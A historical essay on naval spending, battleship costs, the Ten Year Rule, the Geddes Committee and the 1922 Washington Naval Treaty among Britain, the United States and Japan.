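# Post-war finances and naval cuts in Britain, the United States and Japan, 1919–1922

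## The three fleets, the price of a battleship and the treaty of 1922

Three large navies remained after the First World War, those of Britain, the United States and Japan. Between 1919 and 1922 all three governments were under pressure to spend less, while planning or building battleships bigger and more expensive than almost any that had fought in the war. On 6 February 1922, after a twelve-week conference in Washington, they signed a treaty with France and Italy that fixed the size of each battle fleet and stopped most new building for ten years. According to 1914-1918-online's *Washington Conference 1921-1922* (2021), this Five-Power Treaty was the first to put effective limits on the great powers' main warships.

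Those warships were capital ships, a term that covers battleships and battle cruisers. A battleship had the heaviest guns and armor, while a battle cruiser carried guns of much the same size but had less armor, which made it faster. For ships built after 1922, the treaty defined a capital ship as any warship, other than an aircraft carrier, with a displacement (roughly, its weight) of more than 10,000 tons or a gun of more than 8 inches' caliber (Foreign Relations of the United States, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1922).

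Naval staffs compared fleets by their capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers. Critics in the British press argued that submarines and airplanes had made these ships a waste of money, and early in 1921 a special British defense sub-committee re-examined the question. Leo Amery, who spoke in the House of Commons for the Admiralty, the ministry that ran the navy, gave the government's answer that August. He told members that sea power still rested on the capital ship, according to Hansard (1921), the official record of debates.

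### The three building plans

Britain had the most ships but hardly any new ones. The treaty's lists name 41 British capital ships, 22 to keep and 19 to scrap. The British replacement table, reproduced by the online archive ibiblio, lists only one of the ships kept as "post-Jutland", the battle cruiser *Hood*. Jutland, in May 1916, was the war's one great battle between battle fleets, and designers afterwards drew on it for ships with better protection and larger guns. Amery warned that any older vessel facing the new foreign ships risked instant destruction from a shell in its magazines. He was asking for money to build four battle cruisers of an improved *Hood* type, with 16-inch guns, to be ready early in 1925. He admitted that even then the navy might fall for a time below the One-Power Standard, the government's rule that it should be a match for any other single navy.

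The American plan was older and much further along. Congress had authorized ten battleships and six battle cruisers in August 1916, but emergency wartime shipbuilding slowed the work. The legal deadline for starting the ships passed, and Congress removed it in July 1919, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Naval Race* (1938). Four of the sixteen were battleships of 32,600 tons; Amery put the other twelve at over 43,000 tons each. In November 1921, one battleship was complete and fifteen ships were under construction, according to the opening speeches and proposal of President Warren Harding and his secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Harding and Hughes, 1921). Some of the fifteen were between 60 and more than 80 percent finished.

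Japan's 8-8 fleet, an idea dating from 1907, was to have eight battleships and eight battle cruisers, none more than eight years old. The planned ships kept changing because the first ones ordered were going out of date before the navy could build the last. In 1920 the Diet, Japan's parliament, accepted a plan to bring the number of modern ships up to sixteen, and the cost put a heavy strain on the national budget.

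Amery assured the Commons that the American and Japanese ships were not "projects" but "construction which is actually in progress". He was right about the United States, but the American list of November 1921 shows only six of Japan's sixteen ships as built or under construction. The *Nagato* was in the fleet, the *Mutsu* was afloat, and four more were on the building slips. The yards had gathered some material for another two and had not laid keels for the last eight, so these ten ships still had to be paid for from future budgets.

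### What a capital ship cost over its life

Governments paid for a capital ship in yearly installments. In May 1921, Amery told Parliament that he expected construction to take about three years from the signing of the contract (Hansard, 1921). The *Hood* had taken three and a half years. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Royal Navy's Ill-Fated Symbol*, the yard began work in September 1916, launched her in August 1918 and completed her in March 1920.

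The Navy Estimates for 1921–22, the Admiralty's yearly spending plan for Parliament, included £1,876,000 toward building the four new British ships and £200,000 for guns and their testing. In the debate on the Estimates, H. H. Asquith, the former prime minister, reckoned that the four ships would cost not much less than £30 million in all. On his figure, this first installment was about 7 percent of the total, and most of the cost would fall on later budgets.

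Cancelling a half-built warship did not recover the money already spent on it. After the Armistice the Admiralty cancelled three sister ships of the *Hood*. Walter Long, the minister in charge of the navy, explained that the builders would receive the cost of the work they had done plus a reasonable profit (Hansard, 1919). Each month of construction therefore reduced what a government could still save by cancelling. By late 1921 the United States had spent the most on unfinished ships, with over $330 million spent on fifteen of them.

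Once in service a ship needed a crew, fuel, ammunition and repairs. An Admiralty table of 1923, in Hansard (1923), puts the yearly cost of the new battleship *Nelson*, then still under construction, at £493,650 in home waters. The main items were:

- pay and allowances, £217,600
- food, clothing and mess gear, £75,400
- ammunition and other armament stores, £67,850
- future pensions, £58,200
- fuel, £28,600
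- repairs, £26,000

The men's pay, keep and pensions made up about 70 percent of the running costs. Over twenty years of service, at constant prices and always in full commission, those costs would come to nearly £10 million, compared with a purchase price of about £7 million. A finance minister could save some money at once by laying up an old ship and paying off her crew, but cancelling a new one saved both the purchase price and the future running costs.

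Larger ships also needed larger building slips, and none in Britain's government dockyards could take a hull the size of the *Hood*. Amery estimated that, with work going on day and night, lengthening one slip at Devonport would cost £350,000 and take 20 months, and lengthening one at Portsmouth would cost £650,000 and take 24 months. He chose to send all four ships to private builders, who had at least six suitable slips ready. The designers had also kept the ships small enough for existing docks, so the Admiralty did not need to build larger ones.

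Navies also had to replace their ships, more because designs advanced quickly than because the ships wore out. The ships that the treaty required Britain to give up included the *Dreadnought*, fifteen years old, the *Lion* and the *Orion*, both nine, and the *Erin* and *Agincourt*, both seven. Some of them could have steamed for another decade. The Japanese rule of keeping sixteen ships, all under eight years old, meant paying for two new ones every year.

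### Why the price rose

Prices from the period need care because officials did not always count the same things. On 18 November 1919 Long gave the cost of the *Hood* as £5,025,000, according to Hansard (1919), but the next day he gave £6,025,000. The first figure left out guns, ammunition and stores.

The pre-war *Queen Elizabeth* class battleships, of 27,500 tons, cost about £2.5 million each, £3.5 million less than the *Hood*. *Cost of Warships* (1919), an item in New Zealand's Manawatu Herald, estimated that the same ship would cost about £4.5 million at 1919 prices. If that is right, inflation accounts for £2 million of the difference, and the other £1.5 million paid for a ship half as large again. Cruiser prices suggest a larger share for inflation. The *Hawkins* cost about £1,570,000, against £700,000 for the pre-war *Kent* of similar tonnage, according to an article of the time in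 the New Zealand archive Papers Past. At that rate, inflation would explain about £3.1 million of the difference between a *Queen Elizabeth* and the *Hood*. But the *Hawkins* was a much more modern ship than the *Kent*, so the £2 million figure is probably more accurate. Merchant ship prices rose far more than warship prices. According to the same article, the price of a 7,500-ton cargo steamer went from £42,000 to £195,000 in five years, and the *Hood* would have cost some £10 million if warship prices had risen as fast.

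Warship hulls cost about £65 a ton in 1913 and £90 in 1924, according to Hansard (1924), a rise of less than 40 percent, but the newest battleship cost £7 million. If hull prices are a fair guide to the whole ship, a *Queen Elizabeth* would have cost about £3.5 million by 1924, and the other £3.5 million paid for a larger and more elaborate ship. The calculation is rough, since guns and armor may not have followed hull prices, but it suggests that falling prices alone would not have brought the cost of a new battleship back to its 1914 level. Labor accounted for £3.2 million of the £7 million, so canceling a battleship also meant lost work in the shipbuilding towns.

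American figures begin lower and rise for a different reason, mainly the growing size of the ships. The Congressional Record's *Naval Appropriation Bill* (1906) shows that Congress set a ceiling of $6 million that year for a battleship without armor and guns. The ship became the 20,000-ton *Delaware*. By July 1916, before the United States had entered the war, the ceiling under debate was $11.5 million for a battleship and $16.5 million for a battle cruiser, both without armor and guns, according to Voteview's *64th Congress > Senate > Vote 188* (1916). The first battleships of the 1916 program were 63 percent heavier than the *Delaware*, which explains most of the 92 percent increase in the battleship ceiling.

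Costs after the war are harder to compare. The $330 million spent by November 1921 averages $22 million for each unfinished ship, with more to pay. That average covers both battleships and battle cruisers, reflects both wartime prices and larger hulls, and presumably includes the armor and guns that the older cost limits left out. Two of the battle cruisers, the *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, later became aircraft carriers. A House report, adopted by the Senate Committee on Naval Affairs, proposed raising their cost limit from $34 million to $40 million each, but part of that sum paid for the conversion.

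The available figures for Japan are totals for whole programs. 平野 (Hirano)'s *第二次桂内閣における海軍拡張計画*, a study of the navy's plans under the Katsura cabinet, puts the cost of the 1910 expansion plan at more than 400 million yen. The growth in ship size is easier to follow. The prewar battle cruiser *Kongo* displaced 27,500 tons, while the seven new ships that the United States asked Japan to scrap in 1921 averaged about 41,000. Even if the price per ton had not changed, each new ship would have cost about 50 percent more than the *Kongo* on average.

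### The treaty's terms

The powers agreed to abandon their building programs and to scrap every capital ship that the treaty did not list by name. They also limited the tonnage each could hold as new ships replaced old ones.

| | United States | British Empire | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ships kept at first | 18 | 22 | 10 |
| Tonnage of those ships | 500,650 | 580,450 | 301,320 |
| Ceiling for replacement ships, in tons | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 |
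| Largest ships that fit under the ceiling | 15 | 15 | 9 |

The ceilings for Britain, the United States and Japan stand in the ratio 5:5:3. France and Italy received 175,000 tons each. Some accounts round the figures down. *The Washington Naval Treaty* (Somogyi and Blanton, 2022), for example, gives 500,000 tons for Britain and the United States and 300,000 for Japan. Britain and the United States would reach equality only later, since the British kept a larger tonnage at first. Under the treaty's timetable, Japan would come down to its final nine ships in 1935 and Britain to its final fifteen in 1936. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches.

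The ratio between the fleets depended on whether unfinished ships were counted. Hughes counted ships in service and the work already done on unfinished ones. He argued in a telegram published by the State Department's Office of the Historian that this put Japan's strength closer to 5 than to 6 against America's 10. The Japanese delegation counted existing fleets and arrived at 147 for Britain, 100 for the United States and 70.5 for Japan, according to 1914-1918-online. Japanese naval planners believed they needed at least 70 percent of an opponent's strength to win a war in their own waters. Japan accepted 60 percent in return for a freeze on new fortifications and naval bases across much of the western Pacific.

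Each country gave up a different mix of old, new and planned ships. The United States lost the most finished work. It gave up seven new battleships and four new battle cruisers, besides older ships, worth about $300 million in all according to a later U.S. Senate document. It completed two further battleships and turned two battle cruisers into carriers. Britain scrapped 19 older ships and cancelled its four planned battle cruisers before their keels were laid. Japan's table, also at ibiblio, lists ten older ships, six new ones and the eight not yet begun. Two of the six new ships, the *Akagi* and *Kaga*, became carriers.

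The halt in building ran for ten years from 12 November 1921. Britain could still lay down two ships of 35,000 tons, France and Italy could start some replacements from 1927, and any power could replace a ship lost by accident. After the halt, a ship had to be twenty years old before it could be replaced. Japan would therefore need to build nine ships over twenty years to maintain its fleet of nine, whereas the eight-year rule of the 8-8 fleet would have required forty.

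The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but it did not limit the number of cruisers, destroyers or submarines a navy could have. Governments had to tell one another the size of each replacement ship and the date its keel was laid, but the treaty did not provide for inspectors. The treaty bound its parties until the end of 1936, after which any of them could leave on two years' notice.

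The treaty took effect only in August 1923, when the last ratifications arrived, but the savings had begun earlier. According to a report of the time in Utah Digital Newspapers, Britain had by then disabled eighteen old ships and sold seventeen, and Japan had kept work on its new capital ships suspended since the signing.

### From the Armistice to the treaty

- 11 November 1918: The Armistice ended the fighting. The Royal Navy interned the German fleet at Scapa Flow in Scotland.
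- 21 June 1919: German crews sank most of that fleet at its moorings. The Allies and Germany signed the Treaty of Versailles a week later.
- 8 July 1919: Congress removed the deadline for starting the ships of the 1916 program.
- August 1919: The British cabinet adopted the Ten Year Rule, which told the armed services to plan on no great war for ten years.
- March 1920: The British government announced the One-Power Standard. The *Hood* entered service the same month.
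- 1920: The Diet accepted the full 8-8 plan.
- November 1920: American voters elected Harding.
- March 1921: The Admiralty told Parliament that it meant to begin replacing old capital ships.
- 8 July 1921: The United States asked Britain, France, Italy and Japan whether they would attend a conference on limiting armaments.
- 27 July 1921: The prime ministers of the British Empire resolved that equality with any other navy was the minimum they could accept.
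- August 1921: The Commons debated the four new ships on the 3rd. In the same month the government appointed the Geddes Committee, a group of businessmen, to find cuts in public spending.
- 12 November 1921: The Washington conference opened, and Hughes proposed that all three navies stop building capital ships at once.
- 13 December 1921: The United States, Britain, Japan and France signed the Four-Power Treaty, a promise to respect one another's Pacific islands. It also brought the alliance between Britain and Japan to an end.
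- 6 February 1922: The five governments signed the naval treaty.

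## Britain's war debt and the Ten Year Rule of 1919

Britain fought the First World War largely on borrowed money. The national debt rose from £650 million in March 1914 to £7,829 million in March 1920, according to Hansard (1925). Taxes rose steeply, and yearly revenue grew from £198 million before the war to £889 million in 1918–19. But the government spent £2,579 million that year, as a table at 1914-1918-online shows. Over the six years to March 1920, revenue covered about 36 percent of spending, according to The Spectator's *News of the Week* (1920).

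The debt kept growing after the fighting stopped. It rose by £708 million during 1919, according to Hansard (1922), partly because the government was still paying war bills and sending men home. Of this increase, £140 million came from conversions, in which investors accepted a lower interest rate in return for bonds with a higher face value.

### Interest, repayment and the American loans

The annual charge on the debt rose from £22.7 million in 1914 to £349.6 million in 1920, according to O'Reilly's *National Debt*. It took about 11 percent of revenue before the war and 26 percent in 1919–20. The later percentage understates the burden because the government counted proceeds from selling leftover war assets as revenue. In the doctoral thesis *Decline of the Dreadnought*, Gamble (1993) estimates that the debt took two-fifths of post-war tax revenue. The 1920 debt charge was nearly seven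 times the navy's pre-war annual cost of about £51 million.

Income tax had already risen from 1s. 2d. in the pound, or about 6 percent, to 6s., or 30 percent. The number of people paying it had grown from 1.2 million to 7.8 million.

Much of the debt also fell due quickly. On 31 March 1919 the government owed £1,412 million in floating debt, meaning loans that ran for months rather than years. Of this, £957 million was in Treasury bills and £455 million in temporary advances from lenders such as the Bank of England. Including maturing bonds and foreign loans, the government had to repay or renew £1,753 million within twelve months, according to Hansard (1919). Its total revenue that year was £1,340 million. Another £1,509 million of National War Bonds would mature between 1922 and 1929 (Hansard, 1919).

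The Treasury therefore had to keep finding people willing to lend again, at whatever interest rate they would accept. If too few would lend, it could borrow from the Bank of England, but this created new money and tended to push up prices. While the budget was in deficit, the Treasury also had to find lenders for new debt.

Britain had also borrowed £1,365 million abroad, including £1,027 million from the United States. It was still a net creditor, having lent its allies £1,741 million by Gamble's count, but these loans brought in little. The Bolshevik government repudiated Russia's £568 million. France and Italy owed £847 million between them, and in October 1919 the government told the Commons that Britain's allies were paying no interest (Hansard, 1919). Interest on the domestic debt stayed in the country, passing from British taxpayers to some 17 million British bondholders, but to pay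 the United States, Britain would have to earn dollars through exports. During the war it had lost many of its overseas customers to American and Japanese suppliers.

### Why the Treasury wanted lower spending and lower prices

Austen Chamberlain, the chancellor of the Exchequer (finance minister), had budgeted for a deficit of £250 million in 1919–20. By summer he knew the figure was too low. On 7 August he warned the Commons that continued spending at the current rate would "lead us straight to national bankruptcy". An opposition speaker read the remark back to him in October (Hansard, 1919), by which time the forecast deficit had reached £474 million. The final figure was £326 million, but ministers could not have known that in August, when they decided how much the navy could spend.

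The armed services were the obvious place to look for savings. From April to late July the government spent an average of £4.44 million a day, including £1.87 million on the army, navy and air force, according to Hansard (1919). Debt charges and a few other fixed payments took £1.08 million, and civil departments took the rest. The government could not cut the interest without defaulting. It had also promised social reform, and after a crowd of former servicemen tried to storm the House of Commons in May 1919, it hastily announced plans for 300,000 new homes. David Lloyd George, the prime minister, told Parliament in August that he had to pay for interest and pensions and could not cut education. He said armaments were the only area where the government could make "considerable reductions", according to Engelsberg Ideas' *The fourth arm of defence*.

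The Treasury wanted lower prices too. In 1918 a committee under Lord Cunliffe, a former governor of the Bank of England, had advised Britain to return to the gold standard, under which anyone could exchange pounds for a fixed amount of gold. If Britain was to return at the pre-war rate, its prices would have to fall back into line with American ones. The committee wanted the government to stop borrowing first, since its borrowing had helped to drive prices up. Spending less would reduce the deficit and help to return the pound to gold.

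Because the debt was fixed in pounds, falling prices increased its real burden, but they also let the services buy coal, food and steel for less. Crafts (2012), in *UK Defence News, 1920-1938*, attributes most of a £16 million reduction in the defense budget for 1923–24 to falling prices.

To cut spending, ministers also had to restore Treasury control, the finance ministry's power to limit what other departments spent. During the war Parliament had voted lump sums for the government to divide as it thought best, according to *Funding the Great War and the Beginning of the End*. In December 1918 the Admiralty learned that its unlimited credit would end the following March. Until Parliament had the Admiralty's new Estimates, the department would need the Treasury's approval before spending money on new warships.

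### The decision of 15 August 1919

In June 1919 Walter Long, the navy minister, asked the Cabinet for £171 million for 1919–20, more than three times the highest pre-war figure. He explained that £75 million was for wartime expenses that would not recur and £45 million for pay increases the Cabinet had already approved. The remaining £51 million was about what the pre-war navy had cost. Chamberlain replied that only the United States and Japan had enough ships to threaten Britain, and that Britain could safely move more of its own into reserve. He asked for a cut of £110 million, which would have left £61 million, almost exactly the target the Cabinet chose a month later.

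Maurice Hankey, the Cabinet secretary, supplied much of the strategic reasoning in a paper of 17 July. He argued that Britain depended on imports and had to move men and money from the armed forces into production. He saw no early danger in Europe, where the only threat he could imagine was a distant combination of Germany and Russia. Japan, he thought, lacked the industry for a modern war against a great power. He called war with the United States "almost unthinkable", but did not want the Royal Navy to become smaller than the American fleet, in case a hostile president used the difference to pressure Britain. He suggested that Britain try to persuade the United States to reduce its fleet alongside the Royal Navy.

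On 11 August Lloyd George discussed the matter with the Cabinet's Finance Committee. Gamble lists Chamberlain, Hankey, Colonial Secretary Lord Milner and Leader of the House of Commons Andrew Bonar Law among those present. Neither Long nor the head of the navy attended. The committee proposed that the services assume there would be no great war for ten years and cut their combined spending to £135 million a year, including £60 million for the navy.

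Long asked much the same question in a paper dated the next day. He wanted to know how long the navy could count on "immunity from war with a Great Power", and also whether it should aim at supremacy over the United States or over any likely combination of powers.

On 15 August, the full Cabinet decided that the services, when "framing revised Estimates", should assume that the empire would "not be engaged in any great war during the next ten years". The minute added that "no Expeditionary Force is required for this purpose", according to International School History's *The Ten Year Rule*. This clause mattered mainly to the army, which had sent such a force to France in 1914. The Cabinet also instructed the navy to spend no more than £60 million a year, start no new construction, and keep to the pre-war standard for the size of the fleet unless the Cabinet agreed to a change. Long told his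 colleagues that Lloyd George understood this standard to exclude the American navy.

The instruction was about budgets and did not forbid all preparation for war. When a member of Parliament asked about it in 1924, the prime minister mentioned a proviso that the services should still allow for expanding their trained units in an emergency (Hansard, 1924). Ministers chose not to announce the assumption in Parliament in 1919. It originally had an end date of 1929, since the government confirmed in March 1923 that the ten years ran from 1919 (Hansard, 1923).

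Many accounts name Winston Churchill, then minister for both the army and the air force, as the author of the rule. Engelsberg Ideas says only that he supported it, and Gamble finds no single proposer in the committee's records. *Winston Churchill and the Ten-Year Rule* (Bell, 2010) rejects the claim that he instigated it. The evidence points to a collective decision, with Hankey providing the arguments and Chamberlain pressing for savings. The rule probably became associated with Churchill because of how he used it as chancellor in the 1920s.

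The Cabinet also hoped to use the decision in diplomacy. In September it sent Lord Grey, a former foreign secretary, to Washington to seek a naval agreement. Grey had made lower naval spending a condition of going. He was to tell the Americans that Britain would not count their navy as a possible enemy when setting the size of its fleet for the coming year. President Woodrow Wilson was too ill to see him, so this attempt to limit both fleets failed, two years before the Washington conference.

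### The £60 million target and the £84 million Estimates

In October 1919 the government published the spending limits in a paper on a "normal year", an imaginary year in which war services, subsidies and loans to allies had ended but wages and prices had not changed. According to Hansard (1919), Chamberlain told the Commons that it was "quite definitely not next year" but a standard for judging progress. The £60 million was therefore a figure for some later date, although it often appears as the navy's budget for 1920–21.

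The Admiralty replied on 24 October that the smallest safe fleet would cost £75 million in 1920–21. It wanted sixteen battleships and four battle cruisers in full commission, sixteen more capital ships in reserve, and 126,000 men. It reckoned that only £58–59 million of the total was for the fleet itself. The rest was £12 million in bills left over from the war and £4–5 million in allowances for sailors' families. On that basis the Admiralty could claim that it was already meeting the target.

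When Long presented the Estimates to Parliament in March 1920, the figure had grown to about £84 million. Crafts gives the amounts for all the services:

| | "Normal year" target | Estimates for 1920–21 |
|---|---|---|
| Navy | £60 million | £84.6 million |
| Army and air force | £75 million | £146.1 million |
| Total | £135 million | £230.7 million |

The navy was 41 percent above its target, and the army and air force together were almost double theirs. Later in the year the services asked for more money, which brought total defense spending for 1920–21 to about £290 million, more than twice the target.

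The £60 million was probably too low from the start for the fleet the Cabinet wanted. The pre-war navy had cost £51 million, and Long told the Commons in July 1919 that higher pay for the permanent navy alone would add £10 million that year (Hansard, 1919). A navy of pre-war size would have cost more than £60 million even if food, fuel and repairs had cost no more than in 1914. The 1920–21 fleet had fewer men, at most 136,000 compared with 151,000, but that saving was much too small to make up for post-war prices. Gamble also thinks ministers allowed too little for bills left over from the war.

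In March 1920 Long announced the One-Power Standard, which was hard to reconcile with the target because the American fleet, the next largest, was still growing. According to Hansard (1920), he said Lloyd George wanted the services to be "severely economical" but also fully efficient. The Cabinet accepted the £84 million without difficulty. By November Chamberlain was complaining that he had no satisfactory evidence that the Admiralty regarded the normal-year figure as a limit.

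### How much difference the rule made

Historians long treated the Ten Year Rule as the basis of Treasury control over the armed services. Gamble quotes the naval historian Stephen Roskill, who believed that the Treasury could block a proposal simply by declaring it contrary to the rule. In *Grand Strategy*, part of the British official history of the Second World War, Gibbs organized much of his account of 1919 to 1932 around the rule's origin, operation and cancellation.

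Ferris (1987) challenged this view in *Treasury Control, the Ten Year Rule and British Service Policies, 1919-1924*. He denied that the Treasury had nearly unlimited power to cut the services in these years and argued that the rule had little effect on their policies before 1924. Ferris (1989), in *The Triumph of Treasury Control and the Ten-Year Rule, 1925–26*, dated the Treasury's victory to the mid-1920s. Bell agrees that the rule became a real means of control from about 1925, but thinks historians have exaggerated its effect even then. In 1928 Churchill, as chancellor, persuaded the government to restart the ten-year period each day until the rule was cancelled. Roskill's description fits this later version better than the instruction of 1919.

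The spending figures support Ferris. If the rule had given the Treasury the power that Roskill described, defense spending should have fallen quickly toward the target of £135 million. By Crafts's figures, it was still £189.5 million in 1921–22. It fell below the target only in 1922–23, to £111 million, after the Geddes Committee's cuts and the Washington treaty. Prices had dropped so far by then that spending was still slightly above the target in real terms. Crafts, drawing on Ferris, also describes how the navy and air force used the rule to their advantage in 1923, arguing that if they could expect ten years of peace from 1919, they had to be fully ready for a major war by 1929. The government then approved large building programs for both.

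Some evidence suggests that the Ten Year Rule did lead to naval cuts. On 18 August 1919, three days after the Cabinet's decision, the Board of Admiralty concluded that the rule made new building programs unnecessary for the next six years. It agreed to stop work on every ship that would not be finished before November. In October Chamberlain reported that the navy had moved five battleships and a battle cruiser into reserve, put another battle cruiser up for sale and cancelled many ships under construction. He put the savings at £16–21 million compared with the Admiralty's July plans (Hansard, 1919).

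The saving was real but hard to credit to the ten-year assumption in particular. The Cabinet had banned new construction and set a spending limit on the same day, and either instruction could have produced the same cuts. The Admiralty also did not accept the assumption for long. In its October paper, it argued that Britain would have to begin building within twelve months unless the United States reduced its 1916 program. Although the rule had not changed, the board had moved from six years without new ships to one year in a little over two months.

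### What kept naval spending down

Most of the fall in naval spending came from the end of the war. The Estimates fell by about £86 million, from £171 million in July 1919 to £84.6 million in March 1920. The earlier figure included £75 million of wartime expenses, and the Admiralty expected only £12 million of such expenses to remain in 1920–21. If the forecast was right, lower wartime expenses explain about £63 million of the drop, or nearly three-quarters. These expenses would have fallen whether or not the Cabinet expected a great war.

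Demobilization was also well advanced before the Cabinet met. The navy had about 407,000 men at the Armistice and 180,000 by late July 1919, and Long expected to release at least 95 percent of those enlisted only for the war by the end of August. More than four-fifths of the reduction to the 136,000 men of the 1920–21 Estimates therefore came before the Ten Year Rule was adopted. The savings were large because sailors had become more expensive. The original Estimates for 1919–20 allowed £26 million for wages, compared with £8.8 million in 1914–15, according to *British Navy Estimates*. That works out at about £93 a man, up from £58.

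The loss of the German fleet removed the main reason for building more ships. Before 1914 British governments had generally wanted a navy equal to the next two largest combined, and they had spent years building ships to counter Germany's. By 1920 the Allies had divided up most of the German ships that had not sunk at Scapa Flow. Long told the Commons that it was difficult to find a possible enemy anywhere. Only the American fleet was comparable to Britain's, and he called the idea of competing with it repugnant.

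The navy had also nearly stopped building. At the Armistice it had 302 warships on order. By July 1919 it was completing only 84, which Long said were either essential or too far advanced to scrap. The *Hood* was among them, but her three sister ships had been cancelled. Three weeks before the Cabinet ordered new construction to stop, Long told the Commons that it practically did not exist. The Estimates of March 1920 contained no new program. According to Hansard (1920), a member with an interest in a Sheffield armor works complained that they provided for only £100,000 worth of armor, all of it for experiments, and warned that the industry's special plant could make nothing else.

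The government could stop building for a time because Britain still had the most capital ships. The Admiralty warned in October 1919 that this lead would not last, since the United States was still building. It calculated that without a building program of its own, Britain would have only the second-largest navy by the end of 1923. Because ships took about three years to build, the Admiralty would have to order them by the end of 1920 to have them ready in time.

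## Britain's four new capital ships and the Geddes Axe, 1920–1922

By the end of 1920 the government had still not ordered any new capital ships. In July 1921 it approved four, at a likely cost of nearly £30 million, while trying to cut almost all its other spending. The Treasury had told every department in May to find savings. On 2 August the Cabinet agreed that a committee of businessmen should look for more, and the next day the House of Commons voted the first money for the ships.

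### The case for new ships

*The Royal Navy, 1922-1930* (DesRosiers, 1966) explains that by autumn 1920 the United States and Japan clearly meant to go on building. The Admiralty put its case for new ships to ministers that November. Walter Long warned that if Britain stopped building, its ships would become obsolete "quite apart from any competition". The government had promised not to race the Americans, so the Admiralty asked for the ships as replacements. This differed little from competing, since the old ships were obsolete mainly because other navies were building better ones.

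Long's successor as navy minister, Arthur Lee, included the new ships in his plans for 1921–22. He also cut the number of capital ships in full commission (fully crewed and ready for sea) from twenty to sixteen, in effect accepting a smaller active fleet in exchange for better ships later. The Admiralty later put the annual cost of the *Nelson* at about £490,000. At that rate, laying up four ships would save at most £2 million a year, and less in practice because ships in reserve kept part of their crews. The saving would roughly cover the first installment on the new ships but fall far short of the later ones.

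The first installment for the four ships was just under £2.1 million. It came from a £2.5 million lump sum for replacing old ships, which also paid for a minelayer, an experimental submarine and work at a torpedo factory. The Admiralty planned to spend £11.8 million on the four ships in 1922–23, more than five times the first installment.

Critics warned that the four ships could lead to much greater spending. According to Hansard's *Commons Chamber* (1921), a Labour speaker complained that members were signing a blank cheque that the Admiralty might fill in for £100 million. Rear-Admiral Murray Sueter, the member for Hertford, reached the same figure by assuming that the navy would order four ships a year until it had replaced all sixteen, and he added another £100 million for bases, floating docks and auxiliary craft. Amery, speaking for the Admiralty, did not confirm in August 1921 that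 more ships would follow, but the following March he told the Commons that they "would necessarily have followed".

There was also some pressure to build capital ships. In February 1921 Lieutenant-Colonel Archer-Shee gave notice of a motion on the "urgent necessity" of laying them down (Hansard, 1921).

### Why the government did not wait for the conference

The American invitation had arrived in July, so the Commons debated the ships expecting a naval conference. Asquith had "grave doubts" about starting them and called it insane to base British shipbuilding on what the United States was doing. Sueter wanted Britain to suspend the ships and have its delegate announce this in Washington as his "key card". He expected the Americans, the French and probably the Italians to follow, and thought economic pressure would persuade Japan.

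Opening the debate, Amery had already argued that waiting would make no difference. He expected the conference to prevent further building programs, but thought it unlikely that any power would offer to scrap ships already built or begun. He said the Americans and Japanese had so many ships under construction that four British ships, or even eight, could not affect the problem. He also argued that the navy could not risk losing the yards and skills it would need in an emergency.

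Three months later, in November, Hughes proved Amery's forecast wrong by proposing to scrap the kind of half-built ships that Amery had thought safe. "I rejoice to know that we were wrong," Amery told the Commons in March 1922, according to Hansard (1922). Sueter had guessed better about what the Americans would accept. But his tactic might not have worked as well, since Hughes made his offer without any British concession, and the four ships gave Britain some new construction of its own to give up.

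The Admiralty wanted both the ships and international talks. In March 1921, the month of the Estimates, Lee told a meeting of naval architects that he would put aside all other business if an invitation came from Washington. Gamble argues that the Cabinet was by then losing faith in the battleship, after public quarrels over Jutland and the submarine. If so, ministers still had enough faith to approve the ships in July. An agreement with the other powers later let them save most of the money without dropping the One-Power Standard.

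### Anti-Waste and the Treasury circular

In 1921 the government was losing parliamentary seats over its spending. The Anti-Waste League, backed by the newspaper owner Lord Rothermere, won by-elections at Dover, Hertford and St George's, Westminster, taking two of the seats from the governing coalition. Sueter, the new member for Hertford, told the Commons that 12,000 of his electors had asked him what all the naval money was for. Rothermere and his brother Lord Northcliffe also owned papers with nearly half the circulation of the London morning press, according to McDonald's *The Geddes Committee and the Formulation of Public Expenditure Policy, 1921–1922* (1989).

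The campaign coincided with a real shortage of revenue. The post-war boom had collapsed in the winter of 1920–21. McDonald notes that more than a third of the government's receipts in 1920–21 came from a tax on excess profits and from special receipts, mainly sales of leftover war property. Neither source could last. Sir Robert Horne, who succeeded Chamberlain as chancellor in the spring of 1921, later told the Commons that the country was in the worst trade depression it had ever known.

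On 13 May 1921 the Treasury sent every department a circular calling for cuts to the ordinary supply services, the spending that Parliament voted each year. The Treasury wanted their cost, excluding debt interest, to fall from £603 million to £490 million in 1922–23. Horne later raised the target from £113 million of savings to £175 million. The departments offered £75 million, which left £100 million to find. Many of the savings they offered were automatic, since prices and wages were falling and some war services were ending.

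The Cabinet gave the job to outsiders, over the objections of some ministers. The National Archives' *Geddes axe* dates the committee's appointment to 15 August 1921. Its chairman, Sir Eric Geddes, was a former railway manager who had been navy minister during the war. The other members were Lord Inchcape, from a trading and shipping firm, Sir Joseph Maclay, a shipowner, and two railway men, Lord Faringdon and Sir Guy Granet. The committee could recommend any economy, but the Cabinet still decided policy, and the committee could only point out what the government would save by changing it.

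Newspapers that had called for economy for months gave the committee a cool welcome. Critics said ministers wanted to hide behind it. Horne defended the committee in a speech in March 1922 (Hansard, 1922), but admitted that £100 million had been a round figure, well above what he expected to save. He had allowed for the committee falling short and for the Cabinet rejecting some of its proposals.

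### What the committee found in the navy

Geddes and his colleagues finished a draft in December 1921, during the Washington conference. In this draft, printed in secret for the Cabinet, the Committee on National Expenditure (1921) first considered defense as a whole. The three services wanted £175.7 million for 1922–23, compared with £80.4 million in 1914–15. The committee took the Ten Year Rule as its premise and was struck that Britain was preparing for war on a larger scale than ever before, even though Germany was beaten and Europe exhausted.

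The committee also wanted to change how the government set service budgets. Before the war the chancellor and the minister had started from the previous year's spending and agreed on a total. During the war the government had to accept whatever the admirals and generals said they needed. Now Treasury officials were criticizing individual items with too little information and time. The committee thought the government should give each service a fixed sum and let it plan within that. The Cabinet had tried to impose a similar limit on the navy in August 1919.

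The Admiralty's provisional Estimates came to £81.2 million, only £1.3 million less than the year before. They included £11.8 million for the four capital ships, whose contracts the Admiralty had by then signed and suspended. The committee made no comment on this money and took no account of any savings the conference might bring. It looked for cuts in the remaining £70 million or so.

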